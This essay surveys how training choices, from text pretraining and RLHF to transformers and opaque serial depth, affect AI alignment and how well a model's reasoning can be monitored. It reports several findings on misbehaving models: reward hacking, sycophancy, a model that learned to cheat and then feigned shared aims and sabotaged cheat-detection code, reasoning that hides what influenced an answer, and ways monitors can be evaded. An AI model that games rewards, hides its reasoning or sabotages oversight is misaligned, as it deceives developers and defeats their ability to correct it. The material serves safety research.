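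A model can learn to predict the next token from text without anyone labelling it, because the text already contains the correct answers. A page of 500 tokens gives the model about 500 predictions to learn from. DeepSeek trained the base model for its R1 reasoning system on 14.8 trillion tokens from ordinary web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so nobody had to write text for the purpose.

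Cost only partly explains this shift. An agent learning office work from scratch would have needed a simulated office and a way to score its work there, and nobody knew how to build either.

Some people argue that training on text gave models three traits that help with safety. First, a model has to learn many human concepts to predict what people write. Second, because it has learned these concepts, people can give it a goal in words instead of writing a mathematical reward. Third, pretraining doesn't reward the model for its effects on the world. The model is scored on predicting text that already exists, so it can't lower its error by acting. It is hard to test whether these advantages would remain at equal capability, because no agent trained only on games has had a language model's general abilities.

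### The language-agents argument

In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini built a general argument on these traits in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans in files as ordinary sentences. Their main example was a simulated town called Smallville. Each resident had a written backstory and a growing list of observations. The program picked out the important observations and prompted the language model to draw general conclusions from them and to write a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking neighbours for their votes.

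Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that this design reduces three problems:

- Designers often write a reward that misses what they want. One team rewarded a robot for the height of the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping that it would stack the brick on a blue one, and the robot learned to flip the brick over. A language agent can simply be told to stack the bricks.
- An agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Agents trained to open chests, in a place where keys were scarce, went on collecting keys when they had more than they needed. A language model already knows what keys are for.
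- People can't easily read a neural network's reasons. They can read a language agent's goals and plans, and stop it if a plan looks dangerous.

They then estimated how much this would reduce the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They describe AGI as an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They started from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's probabilities for four statements, each of which assumes that AGI exists and that the earlier statements are true. They tried a large and a modest reduction in the first three probabilities.

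| Statement | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI that performs similarly | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

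Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate the overall reduction at roughly a factor of ten. But their two examples give factors of about 200 and 5, and neither is based on a measurement. Their calculation shows how large the reduction would be if they were right about how easy language agents are to align.

### Objections to language agents

A language agent relies on a language model to write its plans. If that model had goals of its own, it could write plans that secretly served them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that nobody tells the model that its output controls an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. They added that the model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so any long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

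The first reply is less convincing now, because developers train language models specifically to work as agents, and the models can often infer from their instructions that they are acting as agents. The second reply still has some force, but it assumes that people would recognise a scheme when they read it. Other researchers had already found that models sometimes justified an answer without mentioning the hint in the prompt that led them to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce this with GPT-4, but experiments from 2026, described below, show that a hint's influence is still often hard to detect in small reasoning models.

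They also considered an agent that is mining the seabed, out of contact with people, when it discovers an intelligent form of life. They accepted that it might keep mining, but replied that a person might do the same and that the agent would at least leave a readable explanation.

When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their argument on the Alignment Forum, a reader raised another objection, asking whether part of their design would be too slow to compete. The reader pointed out that Paul Christiano had worked on a similar design and had proposed expensive protections against attacks on its base model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to spread because they would be more capable and easier to use, and because customers prefer systems they can understand. But they warned that developers would invest in RL if RL agents performed better, and suggested adding RL modules for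 narrow tasks.

Developers went further and used RL to train the language model itself. The resulting agents still receive goals in words and write readable plans, but their training also rewarded the model for getting results. Leading systems are now both language agents and RL agents, although the argument treats the two as alternatives.

The philosopher Yum raised a different worry, that AI that is easier to align is also more useful to people who want to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini shared many of Yum's concerns but replied that the original argument was about catastrophes in which people lose control of AI. That reply narrows the claim and leaves open whether language agents make the world safer overall.

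### Human feedback as a better product

A model trained only on text often fails to do what people ask. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote a list of similar story requests. The list was a plausible continuation of the text but no use to the person asking.

RL from human feedback (RLHF) fixed much of this. Researchers had first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team then applied it to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers from the models, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally,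 the team used RL to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. A company could therefore offer a better product with a model less than a hundredth of the size, which needs much less computation per answer.

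The alignment tax was negative for customers, but RLHF at first made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the RL training. They considered a low tax important for safety, since "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

The improvements were largest in what customers would notice. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it had no advantage without that request and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxicity. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite a case in which it explained how to steal without getting caught. RLHF had made the model better at doing what people asked, which improves safety only when they ask for something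 harmless.

Systems can also hack a reward based on people's approval. In one early experiment, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball. Language models trained with RLHF tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Commercial selection does little to correct this, because customers may be satisfied with a model that flatters them.

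### Rewarding the steps or the result

Human judgement is expensive, so Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor rank most sets of answers. A program can check the answer to a maths problem for almost nothing, but it usually checks only the result, and a model can reach the right result by bad reasoning. Rewarding each step of the reasoning instead keeps the model closer to methods that people understand and approve of.

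*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind, using a 70-billion-parameter model and primary-school maths problems. People checked the reasoning behind correct answers.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
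| RL on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| RL on final answers, reward model picks the best attempt | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| RL on steps, reward model picks the best attempt | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show why rewarding results is attractive. The models got almost the same number of answers right, but the second needed only one to four tokens of human-supplied answer for each problem, while the first needed hundreds. Rewarding results also led to worse reasoning. One model correctly worked out that a person uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote in its working that "there are 2 days in a day".

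The measurements of reasoning are noisy. The 12.4% could be from 2.1% to 22.8%, and the 3.8% from 0.5% to 7.1%, depending on whether one or both raters had to spot a mistake. Uesato and colleagues also found a cheaper way to get most of the benefit. They trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, but its scores agreed with people's judgements of the steps more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels (77%). Using it for RL cut flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. They suspected that this works in maths because bad reasoning rarely produces the right number. In other areas, bad behaviour can help. For example, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

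For systems that act in the world, rewarding steps also reduces the incentive to change users' preferences. Suppose an assistant is rewarded for users' satisfaction at the end of the month. It can raise its reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when the assistant takes it, a later change in users' preferences can't raise the reward for that action. The action may still change their preferences, but training no longer favours it for that reason.

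OpenAI then found a case where rewarding steps also gave better results. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used models based on GPT-4 and much harder maths problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the team trained a reward model to predict the probability that each step was correct. Multiplying these probabilities gave the solution's score, so a solution with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30 got 0.29. The language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose one.

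On recent science and maths exams, the step-based reward model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for one trained on final answers. The two had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran smaller experiments in which only the type of label differed, and step labels gave better results at every amount of data. They called this a negative alignment tax, because the method that rewards reasoning people endorse also performed better. But they used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions, and deliberately left RL for later work.

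### Why DeepSeek dropped step-by-step rewards

DeepSeek did use RL, on a much larger scale. Its R1-Zero model got one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning in the right place, and programs checked both. The RL algorithm, GRPO, saves memory because it doesn't need a second large network to estimate the value of an answer. During training, R1-Zero's score on a difficult school maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it learned to check its work and try other methods, although nobody had shown it how.

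*DeepSeek-R1* also reports that the company tried and abandoned a reward model for individual steps and a tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a partial answer.

| Method | Reason for dropping it | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Step rewards | A single "step" is hard to define outside neat problems | Technical |
| Step rewards | Automatic labels for steps may be poor | Technical |
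| Step rewards | Labelling by people doesn't scale | Cost |
| Step rewards | The model learns to hack the reward model | Technical |
| Step rewards | Retraining the reward model takes computation and complicates the process | Cost |
| Tree search | Text has far too many possible continuations, and limiting them traps the search in poor answers | Technical |
| Tree search | A network that judges partial answers well is hard to train | Technical |

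Tree search, then, failed for technical reasons, but for step rewards the technical reasons are hard to separate from cost. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. If each answer had as many steps as the average solution in Lightman and colleagues' data, people would have had to label some 57 million steps, and R1-Zero's reasoning was often much longer than those solutions. DeepSeek could afford only a learned substitute for human judges, and the substitute could be hacked. With unlimited expert labels, hacking would probably have been a smaller problem.

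DeepSeek's experience is consistent with that of Lightman and colleagues, who had used step-based reward models to choose between finished answers. DeepSeek also found the models good at this, but during RL their advantage was too small to justify the extra computation. It cautioned that its failures don't prove either method unworkable.

The switch to automatically checked answers was cheap. DeepSeek estimates that turning its base model into R1 cost $294,000, assuming each GPU rents for $2 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of the base model and of earlier experiments.

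R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek responded by giving R1 a small number of readable examples to start from and a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding performance and left maths about the same. DeepSeek accepted this small alignment tax because people prefer reasoning they can read. This commercial choice also helped monitoring, though text in a single language may still leave out the steps that mattered.

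### Reward hacking under automatic checks

Rewarding results does not necessarily increase reward hacking. DeepSeek chose programmed checks partly because they were harder to hack than learned reward models. When it trained a model with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. It therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's second round of RL. A programmed check of a number is hard to hack, but a set of software tests is much easier, because the model can write code that passes the tests without doing the job.

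*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that hacking is no longer a collection of separate bugs, because language models can reason about how they are being evaluated. If that is right, fixing loopholes one at a time will not be enough. Rogero's finding that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways is consistent with this. However, newer models are usually both more capable and trained with more RL, so we can't tell from this evidence how much of the added sophistication comes from the training signal.

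A model that learns to cheat in training can also learn other misbehaviour. In an experiment reported in November 2025, Anthropic told a model about possible hacks, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production RL that were known to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. When Anthropic told the model that cheating was acceptable during training, it still cheated, but showed much less of the other misbehaviour.

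That result suggests that the human concepts a model learns from text can also do harm. In human writing, people who cheat tend to do other bad things, so a model rewarded for cheating may take on their other traits too. Telling the model that it is allowed to cheat breaks this association. Because the researchers supplied the hacks and picked the environments, the experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to other bad behavior in realistic training, but not how often it does.

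Developers may be able to keep the cheap signal and reduce the hacking. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied RL on maths problems. The main directions in which training moved the parameters changed much more in runs where the model hacked its reward than in clean runs. Restricting each update to directions taken from a clean reference delayed the hacking and preserved more of the model's real ability. The delay is useful to a developer who plans to stop training anyway, but the hacking might still appear in a longer run. Like the evidence that evolution strategies discourage hacking, this result comes from much simpler tasks than those in commercial RL.

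### Readable reasoning as a free gift

Rewarding only the result helps oversight because the model isn't directly rewarded for making its reasoning text look good. R1's helpfulness reward ignored the reasoning, but its safety reward scored the reasoning along with the answer, which could teach a model to leave harmful reasoning unwritten.

Earlier studies had found that monitorability often improves early in this kind of training, although nobody is rewarding it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general the effect is. They trained two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, using GRPO and rewards only for correct answers and format. To measure monitorability, they mostly put hints into questions and asked another language model to judge, from the reasoning, whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is:

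share of influenced answers it catches × share of uninfluenced answers it clears

A monitor that catches 80% of the first kind and clears 70% of the second scores 0.56. The table shows the average gain across the two models, with the later gain measured from the best score in the first 300 updates.

| Training data | Gain in updates 0–300 | Further gain in updates 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
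| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain in monitorability came early, and its size depended on the data. Training on instructions with precise constraints helped most, even when it came after other training. With this as the final stage, the larger model scored 0.64, the highest in the study, but a monitor would still make many mistakes at that level. Better task performance did not reliably bring better monitorability.

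Two further results are discouraging for commercial training. When Xiong and colleagues let the smaller model write up to 8,192 tokens during training instead of 4,096, its average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although it became slightly better at the tasks. When they trained it on hard problems, it scored 0.21, compared with 0.39 when they trained it on easy ones. Leading developers want long reasoning on hard problems, so they may get less of the benefit than these averages suggest. The study also didn't test models as large as theirs, which could behave differently.

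The score may be too high for some models. It rose with the models' attention to the question, but tended to fall as they attended more to their reasoning when writing the answer. A model might therefore mention a hint in its reasoning and still reach its answer in some other way. As a check, the team changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning to see whether the answer changed too. The results mostly agreed with the original score for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

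A developer could reward monitorability directly instead of leaving it to chance. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) does this by having a language model make two separate checks. It reads only the answer to see whether it follows a hint or other influence placed in the prompt, and only the reasoning to see whether it openly gives that influence as a reason. The reward encourages the model being trained to disclose the influences it relies on. However, the reasoning is no longer protected by being left out of the reward, and Xiong and colleagues cite several studies in which training against a monitor made reasoning less trustworthy. Rewarding disclosure is less risky than penalizing bad reasoning, because the model has less to gain by hiding what influenced it. But it could still learn to write whatever disclosure the judge rewards, regardless of what actually decided the answer.

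## Transformers, parallel training and readable reasoning

Language models write out long reasoning partly because their architecture, the transformer, can't do that much step-by-step work any other way. This limit applies whatever a developer rewards. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 to translate text better with less training, and the need to reason in writing was a side effect.

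### Why recurrent networks lost

Before 2017, the leading systems for translation and language modelling were mostly recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text, called the hidden state. At position t, it combines the previous summary with the new token x:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The network can't start on the thousandth token until it has finished the 999th. This leaves much of a graphics chip idle. Developers can use more of the chip by processing many texts at once, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) points out that long texts take up so much memory that only a few fit.

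Their transformer has no running summary. In each layer, every position produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares each position's query with the keys of other positions, then averages their values, giving more weight to the keys that match best:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole text, and d is the length of each key. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The weighted averages of the values in a layer don't depend on one another, so the chip can compute them all together as a few large matrix multiplications. During training, a mask hides the later tokens from each position so that the network can't copy the token it should predict. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a recurrent layer needs 1,000 steps in a row,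 while a six-layer transformer needs six rounds.

This works only if the whole text is available in advance, as it is in training. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that both designs have to generate text one token at a time. The transformer's big saving was therefore in training.

Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model in 12 hours and their larger one in 3.5 days, on one machine with eight graphics processors. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The table gives English-to-French results. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks.

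| System | Type | BLEU | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL | Recurrent | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT + RL, ensemble | Recurrent | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | Convolutional | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, larger model | Attention only | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The transformer beat the recurrent ensemble with about a fiftieth of the computation. The convolutional system could also process all positions at once, so parallel training can't fully explain the transformer's advantage. Another reason, according to Vaswani and colleagues, is that attention links any two words in a single step. A convolutional network links nearby words and needs extra layers to link distant ones, and a recurrent network carries information through every word in between. Longer paths make it harder for a network to learn that two words are related.

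*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, a recurrent design, grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At sixfold yearly progress, a 29-fold disadvantage is a delay of about 1.9 years. Estimates differ a lot, though. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the transformer's advantage over earlier designs at 7.2 times, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. These figures include only the number of operations, not the time a chip sits idle while running a recurrent network.

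Transformers won out over recurrent networks at first because they cost less to train. In 2017, recurrent networks could translate almost as well, but only with many times the computation. Nobody knows whether any amount of spending would have let them match today's language models, because nobody has trained one at that scale.

### Why long reasoning has to go through text

In a transformer, layer 10 takes input only from layer 9, at the same position or earlier ones. Each step of a computation therefore needs another layer, until the model writes a token and starts again from the first layer. A recurrent network passes its hidden state from one position to the next within the same layer, so its unwritten computation can continue for as long as the text does.

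Suppose the task is to square a number, add one, keep the remainder after dividing by a huge prime, and repeat this 10,000 times. There is no known way to get the last result without computing the ones before it. A transformer with 50 layers can't do so many sequential steps in one pass, so it has to write down intermediate results. A recurrent network could in principle do some of the steps at every token while writing only dots.

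Theorists have linked this limit to the transformer's speed in training. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that circuits with a fixed number of layers can do anything that a transformer with limited numerical precision can do in one pass. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, this means that such a transformer can't reliably solve systems of linear equations in one pass. They suggested that any design as easy to train in parallel will have similar limits. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) adds that a transformer can overcome these limits by writing out its reasoning.

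Newer recurrent designs fit the suggestion so far. According to *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), researchers have made some recurrent networks trainable in parallel by keeping their updates linear, but theoretical results show that those networks are in the same weaker class as transformers. General nonlinear recurrent networks are probably more powerful, but they still have to process training texts one token at a time.

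If Merrill and Sabharwal are right, the parallelism that made transformers cheap to train also makes them reason in writing. Developers who want long unwritten reasoning would then have to accept more sequential computation, as they do in looped and latent-reasoning models. But these theorems describe what happens as texts grow without limit, so they don't determine how much a particular 60-layer model can work out before it writes anything.

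### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, introduced opaque serial depth to put a number on this, and Engels and colleagues later applied it to DiffusionGemma. The method breaks a network into a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The depth of the circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of the function is that of the shallowest one:

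depth = minimum over circuits C of (longest path in C)

The circuit must not be too large relative to the number of parameters, because otherwise a lookup table with the right output for every input would make almost any computation look shallow. To measure opaque serial depth, someone marks the points in the circuit that a person can read, such as the written tokens, and takes the length of the longest path from one marked point to the next.

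The paper's example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. A hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. All the multiplications in a layer happen at once, so they add only 1 to the depth. The circuit can add four numbers in two rounds, first adding them in pairs and then adding the two sums.

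| Layer | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

Adding layers increases depth much more than widening them does. Doubling both hidden layers to eight units would raise the depth only to 11, since adding eight numbers takes three rounds instead of two. Adding a third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13.

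Nobody can search all possible circuits for a large model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by finding one reasonably shallow circuit for each. They did this by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound at the longest text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

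In the smallest model, 22 layers attend to only the last 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole text, and each has a depth of 181 at the maximum length. Reading in a token and choosing the next one add 48, so the total depth is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times its depth.

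The depth also grows slowly with the length of the text. For L layers, T tokens and D numbers per position, the growth rates are:

transformer: O(L(log T + log D))

recurrent network: O((L + T) log D)

The O means the formulas leave out constant multipliers. With L = 50, T = 100,000 and D = 4,096, log₂ T rounds up to 17 and log₂ D is 12. The transformer's figure is then 50 × (17 + 12) = 1,450, and the recurrent network's is 100,050 × 12 = 1,200,600, about 830 times as large. Doubling the length of the text raises the transformer's figure to 1,500 and roughly doubles the recurrent network's.

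These two numbers compare growth and are not estimates for real models, whose layers each contain many operations. A recurrent network may also use little of its depth. To use more, it would have to learn computations that run through thousands of steps, which Vaswani and colleagues thought recurrent networks struggled to do. So the design of a recurrent network as capable as today's transformers would have allowed it to do most of its reasoning without writing it down, but it isn't certain that it would have done so.

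A system's depth can also depend on memory outside its network. If the system stores activations there and reads them back in later tasks, it can build on its own unreadable results indefinitely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found no bound on such a system's depth in terms of L, T and D. Notes stored as text don't have this effect, because people can read them.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The mixture-of-experts design, which was adopted to save cost, has probably reduced opaque serial depth. In a model of this kind, such as the Switch Transformer, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and the model saves arithmetic by using only a few of them for each token. The experts sit side by side, so adding more makes the model wider and hardly affects its depth.

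Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that estimates depth from a model's code, and tried it on a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion parameters, of which it uses 11 billion per token. The program's bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which does a similar amount of arithmetic. (The program's bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand.)

However, the two models also differed in ways unrelated to experts. The mixture-of-experts design had 28 layers and was assessed with a text of 512 tokens, whereas Gemma had 48 layers and was assessed at its maximum length of about 128,000. Text length makes little difference to the result, but the number of layers makes a large one. The figures per layer are 146 for the mixture-of-experts design and 235 for Gemma, and part of that gap comes from extra steps in Gemma's layers that are unrelated to experts. The result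 supports the weaker claim that developers keep the depth down when they increase capability by adding experts rather than layers. A fair test would compare two models that perform equally well.

### Which steps count as readable

The measure depends on someone deciding what a person can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested asking whether people can use a given point in the circuit to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or whether training pushed that point towards human language. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the second idea into a rule that people can apply before training begins.

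Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, a written token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, nobody has added new symbols or raw activations to what the model can output at that point, and nobody has trained the model to treat its tokens as a code for something else. Tokens still count as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even when it garbles the text. The researchers chose this because nobody can know before training how garbled the text will become. A model with a low score can therefore still write reasoning that people can't follow.

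For a standard transformer, they give this approximation, with d for the width and S for the length of the text:

depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

For a model with 50 layers, a width of 4,096 and 100,000 tokens, the approximation gives 50 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,100. For Gemma 3 27B, it gives about 5,300, less than half the earlier bound. The two papers count operations differently, so their figures shouldn't be mixed.

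By this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly over recent years. Developers have been able to get more sequential computation more cheaply by letting models write more. Kimi-K3 has more depth per layer than most models because some of its layers are recurrent. The arithmetic needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, which gives developers a reason to bring recurrence back for long texts. Sheffield and colleagues find the change in Kimi-K3 somewhat concerning. They attribute the high score of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to a flaw in their definition, which counts long chains of operations that do very little computation.

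Depth is also part of the public argument about Astra. Pachocki said that OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues reply that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

### An opportunity that could disappear

Korbak and colleagues, a group of about 40 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, published their position paper in July 2025, before anyone had calculated these figures. They called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. They were hopeful mainly because a model that wanted to copy itself out of its developer's computers or sabotage a project unnoticed would probably have to plan at length, and therefore in writing. They admitted that some serious harms may not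 need difficult reasoning.

On easier tasks, which a model can do without writing out its reasoning, a monitor can rely only on the model's propensity to write it out anyway. Written reasoning that contains the whole plan and nothing suspicious is then very little evidence of safety. It is some evidence when the model couldn't have done the task without writing its reasoning out.

Several ordinary development choices could weaken both. Much larger-scale training that rewards only outcomes might let the text drift away from normal language. Training answers to look good can also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Even careful use of a monitor carries a risk. If developers use it to find and fix reward hacking in one training run after another, they will tend to select for hacks that the models didn't write about, because the monitor misses those.

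Korbak and colleagues asked developers to test how monitorable their models are, publish the results and take them into account before training or releasing a model. For example, a developer might release an earlier version if monitorability fell late in training. Korbak and colleagues didn't recommend showing the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but developers would then be under pressure to make the text look respectable. During the Astra dispute, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was a co-author of Korbak's paper.

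### Why low depth doesn't make the text honest

Opaque serial depth limits how long a chain of unwritten steps can be, but not how much a model can compute in parallel within those steps. A few thousand operations in a row are also easily enough for a short, harmful decision. A model could write an honest, detailed plan for fixing a program while deciding, without writing it down, to leave a security hole. Korbak and colleagues warn that this could happen even on hard tasks, when only the harmless part of the reasoning needs to be written down.

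The words in a model's reasoning could also carry a hidden meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite work showing that a transformer can in theory hide a computation in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor could detect it. The main safeguard is the habits that models learn from human text, and a depth calculation can't confirm that a model has those habits.

Readable intermediate results don't show how the model got from one to the next. If a text diffusion model writes "The answer is 8" on one pass and "The answer is 7" on the next, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

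Experiments can test some of this. Researchers can replace a model's reasoning with a paraphrase that keeps the ordinary meaning. If the model still does well, it was probably relying on that meaning and not on a hidden code. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, since the unfamiliar wording may have confused the model. In other experiments, researchers asked models to evade a monitor while doing tasks that require written reasoning. The models struggled, which supports the argument from necessity. But they may get better at this, since a November 2026 study by OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both improve a model's control over what its reasoning contains.

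### The monitorability tax

If readable reasoning has value, it helps to know what it costs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a study that measured part of the price. The researchers built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- In intervention tests, they changed something in the task, as Xiong and colleagues did with hints, and checked whether a monitor could spot the effect in the reasoning.
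- In process tests, they used problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of certain theorems, and checked whether a monitor could identify the one the model used.
- In outcome tests, they used behaviour that they could verify independently, such as cheating on a coding task, and checked whether a monitor could predict it.

Their metric, g-mean², has the same form as Xiong and colleagues' score. It multiplies the share of cases caught by the share rightly cleared, so a useless monitor can't score well. If a model cheats in 5% of cases, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time, but it catches nothing and scores 0. A monitor that flags everything also scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released the code for the metric and most of the datasets, along with a way to filter out cases in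 which random variation obscures the effect of the intervention.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning did much better in almost every test than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Monitorability was weak on some tests, including one of whether models admit in their reasoning that they are telling users what they want to hear. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little.

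To measure the effect of size, the team trained a series of models whose pretraining computation varied about a hundredfold, making the larger ones both deeper and wider. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding problems. The team ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at equal capability. It found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation needed to run the smaller model this way a monitorability tax.

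Suppose, for example, that a large model costs 10 units per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 10,000 units. A small model costs 2 units per token but needs 8,000 tokens, so it costs 16,000 units. The tax is the extra 6,000 units, or 60%. A developer willing to spend 16,000 units could instead let the large model write 1,600 tokens and would probably get a slightly better answer. The tax can therefore also be measured as the capability lost at the same cost, and OpenAI found this loss to be small.

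The finding fits the argument from depth, since a shallower model has to write down more of its work. But the larger models were also wider and had learned more, so the experiment doesn't show that depth was responsible. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. The capability tests resembled the training problems, so the small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. The comparison also left out waiting time, and a customer may mind waiting for 8,000 tokens more than the price.

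Left to themselves, customers would usually choose the large model because it answers sooner and costs less to run. A developer could reduce the tax by monitoring more closely only when something looks wrong. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". This improved monitorability, especially when the model had first reasoned only briefly. The reasoning before the follow-up answer was more revealing than the answer itself. The method requires extra computation only for the answers that developers choose to check.

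The study's reassuring results are for models from 2025. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Developers may therefore have to pay more for the same monitorability, or find a way to restore it in training.

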